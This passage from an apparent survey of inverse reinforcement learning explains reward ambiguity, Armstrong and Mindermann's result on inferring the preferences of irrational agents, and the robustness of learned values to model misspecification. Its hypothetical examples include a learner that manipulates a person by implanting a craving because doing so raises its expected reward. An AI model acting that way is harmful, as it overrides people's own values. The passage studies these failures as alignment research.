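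The remaining ambiguity under the two noisy models is harmless in that environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether ambiguity matters. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions it can't distinguish would lead to the same result when used for that purpose.

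### Watching the same person elsewhere

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds of ambiguity. **Representational** ambiguity comes from the choice of units and zero point, such as whether a machine records someone's rewards in dollars or cents, and it makes no difference to what anyone would do in any environment. **Experimental** ambiguity arises because the learner has seen the person in too few environments, and observing them in new ones can remove it.

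Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also value a square y, though less than x, and pass through y whenever a shortest route allows. Suppose the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the second explanation is right, and the choice also shows roughly how much the agent values y compared with x. The egg buyer's records were ambiguous in the same way, and offering the buyer expensive eggs from caged hens could resolve the ambiguity.

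An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can recover the reward of every state, apart from units and zero point. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of leading to the best state, the state being tested is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these tests can run at once, so about 27 experiments would be enough for 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, provided each experiment shows what the agent would do in every state.

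Nobody can rearrange a person's life like this, so Amin and Singh also tried a more limited experimenter, who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many estimates was wrong by more than 5 about some square. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible worked much better. Full recovery may also be unnecessary. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that an incompletely identified reward function can still be used in a new environment if the environments it was learned from differ enough.

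Observing behaviour in new environments does not remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because the potentials cancel wherever the actions lead. Amin and Singh avoid this ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. In the garden example, that assumption would leave only a constant and the units undetermined, but it would also exclude the man's true reward, which depends on the effort of going out and not on the state he is in.

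### When the ambiguity matters after all

People usually want a machine to act in situations beyond the one where it learned, but Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee no longer holds once the environment or the discount factor changes.

Suppose a machine that learned R′ from the man in the garden plans for him with a discount factor of 0.99, because its designers want it to give more weight to long-term rewards. Under his true rewards, going out and staying out is worth −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98. Under R′, it is worth 17 − 99 = −82, going out and straight back in is worth 17 − 19.8 = −2.8, and staying in the house is worth 0. The machine would therefore keep him indoors, even though R′ predicted every choice he made.

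Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, after even the slightest change in the discount factor, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows. This is a worst case. If the machine used a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.99, the potential of the garden would have to be above 82 for R′ to recommend staying indoors, and going out would then have to be worth more than 70 to a man whose true rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The behaviour doesn't rule out such a hypothesis, but a learner whose prior favours modest rewards would give it little weight, so a small change would probably do little damage in practice.

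A change in where actions lead causes a different problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone walks on a slippery grid. A step to the right takes them directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for each of these three moves, and another could give −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for a step to the right. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and moves straight up or down have none, both reward functions predict the same walk.

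When the floor dries, every step goes where the walker aims it. Going right is now best under the first reward function, while going left is best under the second. The learner could not have told the two functions apart because no one in its data chose to move directly right without also risking a diagonal step.

This is likely to matter for capable assistants, since they are partly meant to make people's actions more reliable. Someone who applies for a job gets some combination of an interview, a rejection and the job, and may value the practice as much as the job itself. An assistant that could guarantee the job would need information about whether the person wanted the job, the practice or both.

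### A complete record of behaviour

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the person chooses. But real people have biases, false beliefs and limited patience, and the learner has to infer these along with the reward function.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version of the problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do even this. To do better than the person instead of copying them, a machine must tell their mistakes from their goals, and the table does not show which actions are mistakes.

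Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved theorems about this situation. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes everything about how the person chooses, including their biases. The learner knows the person's policy π in full and looks for pairs that produce it:

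p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof is one line: for any R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Alice, who relaxed for eight days and finished her paper on the ninth, might want to be an astronaut but be made in such a way that she would act the same whatever she wanted. This explanation is absurd, but it is consistent with everything she did.

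The table shows five pairs that fit Alice's nine days equally well. The first is how most people would describe her. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate pairs, and the last reverses the first.

| What Alice wants | How she turns it into action | What a machine serving this would do |
|---|---|---|
| To finish the paper without much effort | Sensibly, except that she puts off unpleasant work | Help her to start sooner |
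| Nothing | She does what she did, whatever she wants | Anything |
| To relax for exactly eight days and work on the ninth | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her as she is |
| To do anything except what she did | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from acting as she does |
| Not to finish the paper, and to make as much effort as possible | She does what a procrastinator with the opposite wishes would do | Sabotage the paper |

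For any person, if the pair (p, R) fits their behaviour, so does the reversed pair (−p, −R). The planner −p treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so the two minus signs cancel.

Extra observations helped in the maze, but they would not help here because the learner already knows what Alice would do in every situation. For any reward function, some planner can explain those actions.

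### Half of the worst possible loss

If the learner can't rule out any reward function, perhaps it could still choose a cautious policy that does fairly well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that it can't. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

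max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function

For example, suppose that under the reward function with the most at stake, the best policy is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. The largest possible regret is then 10, and a policy worth 6 has a regret of 4. But the reversed reward function also fits the person's behaviour. Under it, the same policy is worth −6 and the best is worth 0, so the regret is 6. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

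The bound covers the worst case over a set of reward functions that includes absurd ones, and it doesn't measure how likely a large loss is. To estimate that likelihood, the learner needs probabilities for the different pairs. Scientists usually get such probabilities by preferring simple explanations.

### Why simplicity may not help

Physicists use simplicity to reject rival theories that no experiment could refute. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to refute this theory, because an engineer who believed it would build the same satellites. But explanations of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead a machine that acts on them to do opposite things.

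Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's complete policy is a million bits long. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because adding a short instruction to apply p to R turns the pair into a program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than this minimum, because a programmer can make each one by adding a few lines to the program for the policy, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for everything else".

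The sensible explanation of Alice may need many more bits. It has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how much worse off each one leaves her, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information is not in the policy. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things. A full account of this bias has to include how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. If their judgements depend on culture, personality or the order of the questions, a pair that matches one person's judgements contains information about that judge as well as about Alice.

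A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description. If the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing what Alice does can't change these odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer, and this is the weak point in their argument. They prove only that the degenerate pairs are within a constant of the shortest. A constant can be decisive, because each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A pair 20 bits longer than its rival is about a million times less likely. If the shortest program for Alice's behaviour happened to work through her actual wants and habits, the sensible pair might be more probable than the degenerate ones.

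In the published reviews from NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer complained that the draft did not justify the assumption about complexity or give any limit on the constant. The authors' reply persuaded this reviewer that the assumption was plausible. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper makes strong claims about human irrationality without any human data. The conjecture seems likely to be true, given how much psychologists still disagree about which choices are errors, but the formal result is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

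Reversing the pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the description, so simplicity gives no strong reason to infer a person's actual values rather than their exact opposite. This argument does not depend on the conjecture.

### Does the answer depend on the programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The argument would fail in a language designed so that the sensible account of Alice is the single character "0" and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict their result to languages that, like every ordinary programming language, can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or putting a minus sign in front of a function.

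Someone who chose the special language would already have to know the right account of Alice, and the choice would put that knowledge into the machine as a prior. The theorem allows this and rules out only getting the knowledge from a neutral preference for short programs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the degenerate pair in which Alice wants nothing, because that pair runs as fast as her policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude it either, since no reward function is simpler than one that is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the pairs with very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no principled reason to require this, and it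 would still allow mixtures of those pairs.

### People seem to do it all the time

People constantly work out what others want by watching them, which makes the result look wrong at first. Observers often agree with one another, the person they watched often confirms that they are right, and their predictions come true.

Armstrong replies that people can do this because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Evolution gave people much the same ability to guess what others want, and they apply it to themselves too. When Alice and two observers agree that she wanted to finish the paper, all three are largely relying on the same inborn assumptions. Their predictions work because people's abilities to predict and interpret one another evolved together. Even Alice's statement that she meant to start earlier is behaviour, and the degenerate pairs explain it as easily as they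 explain her relaxing.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term **normative assumptions** for assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. No observation can establish them. David Hume similarly argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

Seen this way, the theorem and the objection are compatible. Designers can give a machine the assumptions that people share, and they often do so without noticing. For example, someone building a clickbait filter collects headlines that people click on but don't really want to read, and uses their own judgement about other people's mistakes to choose them. This works well as long as the headlines are familiar and the designer understands the readers. Armstrong expects the shared assumptions to become unreliable in very unfamiliar situations, and they already vary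 somewhat between cultures. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

The designer can also rule out three accounts of Alice by making two assumptions that hardly anybody would object to. The first is that people's actions serve their wants better than random actions would. This rules out the reversed account, in which she always does what she wants least, and the account in which she wants nothing. The second is that everyone makes some mistakes, which rules out the account in which all her actions are perfect.

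The remaining question is which actions are mistakes, and people disagree about it. In a discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one participant described a person who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps they like it, or perhaps they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. But if a machine may treat drinking coffee as a mistake, it may also treat not taking heroin as one, since the person would eagerly want more after trying it. Both accounts can fit everything the person does and describe someone who acts sensibly most of the time.

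### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so it might seem not to apply to evidence from inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an example about poker. A player holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently, and she calls.

If she wants to win money, she is relying on the odds. But perhaps she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she is trusting his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

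If the player were a computer program, an observer could read its code. A program that estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50% appears to want money. A program that estimates its chance from the opponent's manner and calls when that chance is below 50% appears to want the opponent to win.

This evidence could settle the question only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no such labels, so a neuroscientist who finds one that rises before a choice still has to decide whether it represents wanting, expecting or fearing. A similar problem arose earlier with a fitted variable that its designer had named "utility". Formally, one could also treat the brain recordings as more behaviour and build a planner that produces them whatever the person wants.

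Even so, such evidence would make the necessary assumptions milder. For example, researchers could assume that people want the options that get a high value in the part of the brain that compares them. This is a normative assumption, debatable in cases such as addiction, but it is much more specific than a preference for short programs, and researchers could check whether it matches people's judgements in easy cases.

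Even deciding what counts as an action can involve an assumption of this kind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a machine that learns from a video in which somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the software that labels the video records the pilot's blow as a choice, the machine will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values. The machine can't correct the label from the video, because the video doesn't show the mental process that led to the blow.

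### Bob again

A more realistic example of the problem is Bob, the smoker who would turn down even a perfect treatment. He might value smoking and pursue it competently, or he might not value it and have a planner that includes an addiction. Both accounts predict the same acts in every situation.

The mild assumptions are consistent with both accounts, since Bob acts sensibly in most of his life under either. But a machine using the first account would make sure he never ran out of cigarettes, while one using the second would at least avoid offering them. Steinhardt and Evans think that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not recover Bob's values even from an endless series of randomly chosen situations. They add that not offering him cigarettes would not be paternalism, because the aim is to respect Bob's own values, not to impose somebody else's.

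For Bob's smoking, it is defensible to say that there is no fact about what he values beyond what he does, and some smokers would say this about themselves. The claim is less convincing as a general rule, because someone who keeps forgetting a password doesn't want to reset it every week. An account of values that implied otherwise would be of little use to anyone building an assistant.

The machine can also create cases like Bob's. If it shows someone manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, their purchases fit both the hypothesis that they now want it and the hypothesis that their wants are unchanged and the machine has overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that considering the first hypothesis unlikely may not be enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose the person's original wants can be satisfied to a value of 10. The machine could instead give them an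 easily satisfied craving, worth 100 if it counts as a real want, while their original wants still reach 9.95. If the machine gives the craving a 1% chance of being real, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.95 = 10.85. This is more than 10, so the machine chooses to manipulate.

### What people choose after reflection

The best-known normative assumption that could handle such cases is that people's choices come closer to their values when they put more effort into making them, for example by thinking for a long time, consulting experts, or trying out each option first. Steinhardt and Evans report that various writers, including Christiano, have proposed treating choices made after enough reflection as a reliable guide to what people value.

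This would turn part of the problem back into prediction, which machines do well. The machine would only have to predict what Bob would choose after a month of careful thought with accurate information about smoking, instead of dividing all his behaviour into values and mistakes. This approach also fits how people usually talk about mistakes. If someone buys a car on impulse and wishes a week later that they hadn't, most people would say the later judgement is the better guide.

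But the assumption needs more detail before a machine can use it. People can reach different conclusions on reflection depending on what they hear first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one choice. A designer would have to decide which arguments the person should hear, from whom, and when to stop.

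The outcome of reflection also depends on the person's condition when it begins. Someone who has never taken heroin and thinks about it carefully will almost certainly decide not to try it. The same person might decide differently if they began reflecting after a week of using it. Nearly everyone would trust the first decision more, but the rule "choose after long reflection" gives no reason to prefer it, so the designer has to add a rule about the condition in which people should reflect.

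There is also little direct evidence about what people would choose after reflection, since they make most of their decisions quickly. A machine would usually have to extrapolate from ordinary behaviour, which may be compatible with several answers. Steinhardt and Evans consider it an open problem to turn the idea into a practical algorithm that learns safely. In Bob's case, the machine might ask him, after making sure that he knew the risks and had gone a few weeks without a cigarette. If he still said he liked smoking, the assumption would imply that he does value it.

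## How far a wrong model of human choice distorts the inferred values

Even if designers agree on what counts as a mistake, their model of behaviour will still be partly wrong, because nobody has a complete theory of how people choose. If a nearly right model leads to nearly right values, psychologists and engineers can make value learning steadily safer by improving their models. If it doesn't, a learner could have an excellent model of human choice and still infer badly wrong values.

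There are mathematical results pointing each way. They differ mainly in which reward functions they allow the learner to consider.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the three standard models tolerate. In their framework, g is the rule by which a person's reward function really produces their behaviour, and f is the learner's behavioural model. A person with the reward function R* behaves according to g(R*). Given unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R_H that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

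f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to the error if R_H is equivalent to R* for every R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R_H and R* to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard, recovering the best policies, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The model meets the stronger standard only if nothing but its value of β is wrong.

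Suppose a diner's true rewards are 3 for fish, 2 for soup and 0 for steak. The menu has a large picture of the steak, so they order fish 50% of the time, steak 40% and soup 10%. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that fish is best, but it ranks steak above soup. This error does no harm while fish is available, but if the restaurant runs out, a system that orders for the diner using the inferred rewards will choose steak instead of soup.

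Even the weaker guarantee does not cover a procrastinator like Alice, who usually relaxes on days when she would do better to work. It also does not cover people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. If a traveller takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection, a Boltzmann learner could infer that the traveller likes direct trains.

The maximum causal entropy model ranks all policies correctly if its only error is the weight it gives to randomness. It also tolerates some other errors by the weaker standard, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of them. The optimality model tolerates no errors by either standard.

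### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function, even by the weaker standard. The same is true of almost any model in which potential shaping does not affect behaviour. This is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

An error in the discount factor compounds with each step of delay. Suppose a patient with a bad back can start a course of exercises. The effort has a utility of −1 now, and the benefit has a utility of 5 after 12 months. The patient's discount factor is 0.9 a month, so the course is worth −1 + 0.9¹² × 5 = 0.41 to them, and under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 they start it 60% of the time. A learner that is given the utility of the effort but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer a benefit of 2.6 instead of 5.

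Now somebody offers the patient a treatment with an immediate burden of 3 and the same benefit after one month. The treatment is worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 to the patient, but the learner calculates −3 + 0.95 × 2.6 ≈ −0.5 and rejects it.

A wrong transition function causes similar errors. If someone applies for jobs with a 10% chance of success, and the learner thinks the chance is 20%, the learner needs to assume that a job is worth only half its true value to them to explain why they apply.

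The standard in these results is that R_H must have exactly the same best policies as R*. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly right discount factor would still give a reward function with similar best policies, and they tested this in their next paper.

### Measuring the error

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* replaces the two standards with a distance between reward functions. The calculation first removes whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies. Potential shaping doesn't affect it, and neither does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. So the calculation replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in these ways. It then scales both to length 1, because the units don't matter either, and takes half the straight-line distance between them.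 If θ is the angle between the two scaled functions, the distance is

d = sin(θ/2)

A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions, at right angles to each other, are 0.71 apart. (The paper describes unrelated functions as about 0.5 apart, but under its formula that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

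The distance d is useful because it limits regret. Suppose a machine switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high. The largest true loss this can cause, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed positive multiples of d. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if d is small.

The learner correctly infers the diner's favourite dish, but the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is 0.73, slightly more than it would be for an unrelated reward function. If the learner switched the diner from soup to steak, the diner would lose two thirds of the difference in reward between the best and worst dishes.

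The paper then identifies exactly which errors keep the distance below a given limit. A Boltzmann learner stays within the limit if the person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward function is within that distance of their real one. So a bias does little damage if it has the same effect as a slight change in what the person wants.

Other modelling errors can distort the inferred values far more. If the learner's discount factor or transition function is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred values cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. If the person's behaviour can depart even slightly from the model in an arbitrary way, that limit rises to 1, so the learner might infer the reverse of what the person wants.

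Such a reversal can happen when preferences are weak. Someone who values tea 0.02 more than coffee chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point makes one look like the other. Neither of them cares much, but the distance ignores strength of preference and counts this reversal as fully as one between strong preferences.

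Fixing the overall size of the reward function does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can account for nearly all of that size. If the part of the reward function that affects choices is neither tiny nor enormous, a small enough disturbance causes only a small error in any finite environment. The upper limit matters because when that part is enormous, the person chooses almost perfectly and so reveals little about the other options.

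The result about the discount factor also relies on extreme rewards, as in the garden example. The patient's learner underestimated the benefit by about half, which is a serious error but not a reversal. Under the paper's definition, a single extreme reward function is enough to make a model count as not robust. The paper suggests that excluding such functions might restore the guarantee, as long as the person's true reward function isn't among those excluded.

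### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by a set of parameters and measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

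Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of human choice can lead to a large error in the inferred values. Suppose someone can set a dimmer switch anywhere between 0 and 1, and one parameter describes how bright they like the room. The learner's model of them is correct except that it omits one quirk. If they like the dark, they are also strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings near full brightness. This range can be so narrow that the model's probabilities are almost right overall, but if the only observation falls inside it, the learner concludes that they like a bright room.

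Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this exists for any data in any task with continuous actions. Even if every observed action is the person's most likely one, the squared error in the inferred values can exceed half its maximum. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirks would have to coincide exactly with the actions the learner happens to see.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which the damage stays in proportion:

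E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here θ* are the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. The expectation E is over possible datasets, and the divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the parameters change, and c measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

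For example, suppose tea is worth 0.85 more than coffee to someone, and the learner considers differences between −3 and 3. The Boltzmann model predicts that they choose tea 70% of the time, but a constant bias from habit raises the actual rate to 73%. The divergence is 0.0022 and c is about 0.04, so the theorem limits the error to about 0.33. The learner infers a difference of 1.0, so the actual error is 0.15. The limit on the error is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so the divergence has to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the limit by a factor of 10.

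The condition can fail even for sensible behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing somebody move up is then evidence for two separate ranges of the parameter.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* criticises this work for using squared distance, which is a poor measure because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. It also criticises Hong and colleagues for saying little about when their condition holds, and for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false for most real problems.

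That last assumption explains why Hong and colleagues can prove that the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. If only one reward function fits best, there is no potential shaping to magnify a small mistake. This protects a learner with a few well-chosen parameters, but not one with a fully flexible reward function. However, a short list of parameters is more likely to leave out something the person cares about, as the egg learner left out the hens.

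The limit for the discount factor is also very loose. In a task with five actions and rewards of up to 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a limit of 500 on the divergence, although a divergence of 1 already means the model predicts badly.

### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the errors were milder than the worst cases. In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some squares contained lava, and each step had a 30% chance of going the wrong way. The learner inferred the goal's value from the person's behaviour, choosing among 64 candidates between 1 and 4 and assuming that the person was nearly optimal. The person actually either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred value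 grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the learner's model of the person and the person's actual behaviour.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players and treated it as the real person. They gave the learner a series of models that ranged from nearly perfect play to the imitation itself. As the models got closer to the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

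This is encouraging, but the last model in the series was the program that had produced the data, so its estimate was bound to be good. Only the steady improvement before that is informative. In each experiment, the learner also knew everything about the reward function except one number, which is the case where the theory predicts the least trouble.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

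Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses: the shopper values the flashy pack 2 units more than the cheap one, or 2 units less. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the purchase makes the robot 88% confident that the shopper prefers the flashy pack. But the shopper saw only that pack, so the purchase gave no information about which one they prefer, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

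Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error in four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. They ran 24 trials of each kind of error and measured regret relative to a robot that used the correct set, so negative regret means the robot with the wrong set did better.

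| Could the person have taken the best route? | What the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many routes | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved just as well as it would have with the right set. The average of 2.06 in the last row comes largely from a few cases of very high regret, the worst of which was 24.7.

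The first two rows are exact opposites because, when the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret in such cases is zero, provided each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

The inference goes badly wrong when the person's choice is the worst of the routes that the robot assumes were available. In one case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that shorter, safer routes were also available, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

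In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. This is a plausible human bias, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot's model wrongly treated a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal as another one the person had rejected. This one mistake led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should include too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst cases less likely, but it would not help the shopper, because the robot's mistake was to include a pack that the shopper had not noticed. The robot would need a model of what people notice in a shop.

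### Modelling a bias or learning it

If designers know about a bias, they can add it to the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, the bias that explained Alice's delay. A hyperbolic model has its own parameters, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity* does not establish whether small errors in them would be as damaging as errors in an ordinary discount factor.

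*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared many biases by changing the equation that a perfectly rational agent uses to calculate the value of its actions. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the results, using the wrong model of the person could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and making the model more accurate reduced these errors. Chan and colleagues also showed that an irrational person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, if the learner models their irrationality correctly.

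Suppose a walker can stop at a viewpoint worth 1 or continue for another two hours to a summit. The learner thinks the summit is equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 7. A perfectly patient walker always continues, so the learner can't learn anything about the summit's value by watching them. A walker who halves the value of a reward for each hour of delay continues only if the summit is worth more than 4. If the learner knows about this impatience, it can tell from the walker's choice whether the summit is worth more or less than 4.

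But if the learner assumes that the impatient walker is patient apart from occasional slips, then after the walker stops at the viewpoint, its most likely estimate will be near 1, even though the true value could be almost 4. The walker's impatience makes the choice more informative only if the learner's model accounts for it.

The alternative is to learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how people plan, including their systematic mistakes. The method needs demonstrations from several similar tasks, and it works only if the person plans in much the same way in each. Otherwise, a change in the person's planning could explain any difference between tasks. Hong and colleagues report that even with such data, the method had difficulty learning biases without prior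 knowledge of them. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from its reward function.

Learning how the person planned could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network could only approximate the planning calculation, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would have to combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

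All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and most used small simulated worlds. Neural networks have become much better at planning since 2019, so the loss of accuracy that Shah and colleagues found may now be much smaller, although the ambiguity remains.

### People who are still learning

The standard models assume that people already know what they like and how to get it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning this, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The service records which films the user chooses but not how much the user enjoys them.

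In one version, the researchers assume only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. The service can then learn the best choice simply by assuming that whatever the person chose last is best. Its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's, on a scale where each choice is worth between 0 and 1.

But it can't learn anything else. Someone who always watches thrillers may like only thrillers or like every genre equally, and either way they never choose badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of such a person's preferences, however much data it has.

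In the other version, the person follows the Boltzmann model, using estimates of their own rewards that gradually become accurate. The service can then count how often they choose each genre and convert the proportions into rewards by taking logarithms. The average error of this method falls to zero over time, as long as the person keeps choosing every genre occasionally.

Suppose someone watches ten thrillers, ten comedies and ten westerns to try them out, and from then on chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, a thriller is worth ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more to them than a comedy. The method estimates this difference at 0.66 after 60 films in total, 1.15 after 330 and 1.24 after 3,030. The error caused by the first 30 films shrinks as the person watches more, but too slowly for most people who want good recommendations.

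These results are theorems with no experiments, and they require the service to know β. The researchers acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner is unrealistic in that it eventually knows its own rewards exactly. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a good method exists for a weaker measure of success based on predicting the person's choice probabilities.

### When the machine misunderstands the environment

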